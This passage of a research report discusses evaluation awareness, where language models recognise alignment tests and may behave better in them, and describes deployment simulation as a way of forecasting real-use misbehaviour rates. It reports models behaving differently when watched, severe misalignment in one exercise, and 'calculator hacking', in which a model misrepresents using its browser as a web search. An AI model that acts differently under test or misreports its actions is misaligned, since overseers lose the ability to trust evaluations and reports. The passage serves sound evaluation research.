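Some evaluators have limited their conclusions because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than it would in deployment. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of a model because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

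### Why the three tools cannot settle the question

Repeated sampling gives a more precise estimate of the model's behaviour in the test, but no information about its behaviour elsewhere. A fingerprint will match even if the model behaves differently elsewhere, because the same weights produce both behaviours. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for tracking changes in a model's behaviour, calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

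Out-of-distribution detection comes closer to supporting a claim about deployment than repeated sampling or behavioural fingerprints do. A model can respond only to its input. If the full inputs, including the system prompt, tools and earlier conversation, had the same distribution in testing and deployment, the behaviour rates would be equal. More generally, the rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. But an evaluator cannot show that this distance is zero, because the model may respond to cues that a classifier misses.

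When a model behaves unexpectedly in deployment, it can also be hard to tell whether it had recognised the earlier tests and behaved better in them, or whether the tests didn't cover the situation. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Claude Mythos 5 showed in the AI Security Institute's exercise. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which suggests that the earlier tests lacked that kind of situation. This gap could explain the lack of warning even if the model hadn't recognised the tests.

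### Tests built from real usage

Measuring failures in real use would avoid the problem, but the results would come too late for the release decision. Companies' usual measurements may not help either. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether it meets its users' needs.

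Williams and colleagues instead try to make the test inputs almost the same as real ones. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and measure how often each known kind occurs.
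4. After release, measure the same rates in real traffic and compare them with the forecasts.

On three measures of awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. The rates in conventional tests differed much more from those in real conversations. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

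The simulated conversations still contain the previous model's answers, which could be a cue that the conversation is a test. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how much the conversation looked like a test. Regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested, as OpenAI did.

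Agents are harder to test this way, because the results of their tool calls depend on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. At first, a model given a real session and a simulated one misidentified the simulated session as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

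The UK AISI built a similar setting that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company. This setting substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. But in a later UK AISI evaluation, every model tested could still reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked.

Comparing the forecasts with the actual rates after release tests all four premises at once, at least for failures the graders can recognise. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, OpenAI's forecasts correlated strongly with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same.

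The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic.
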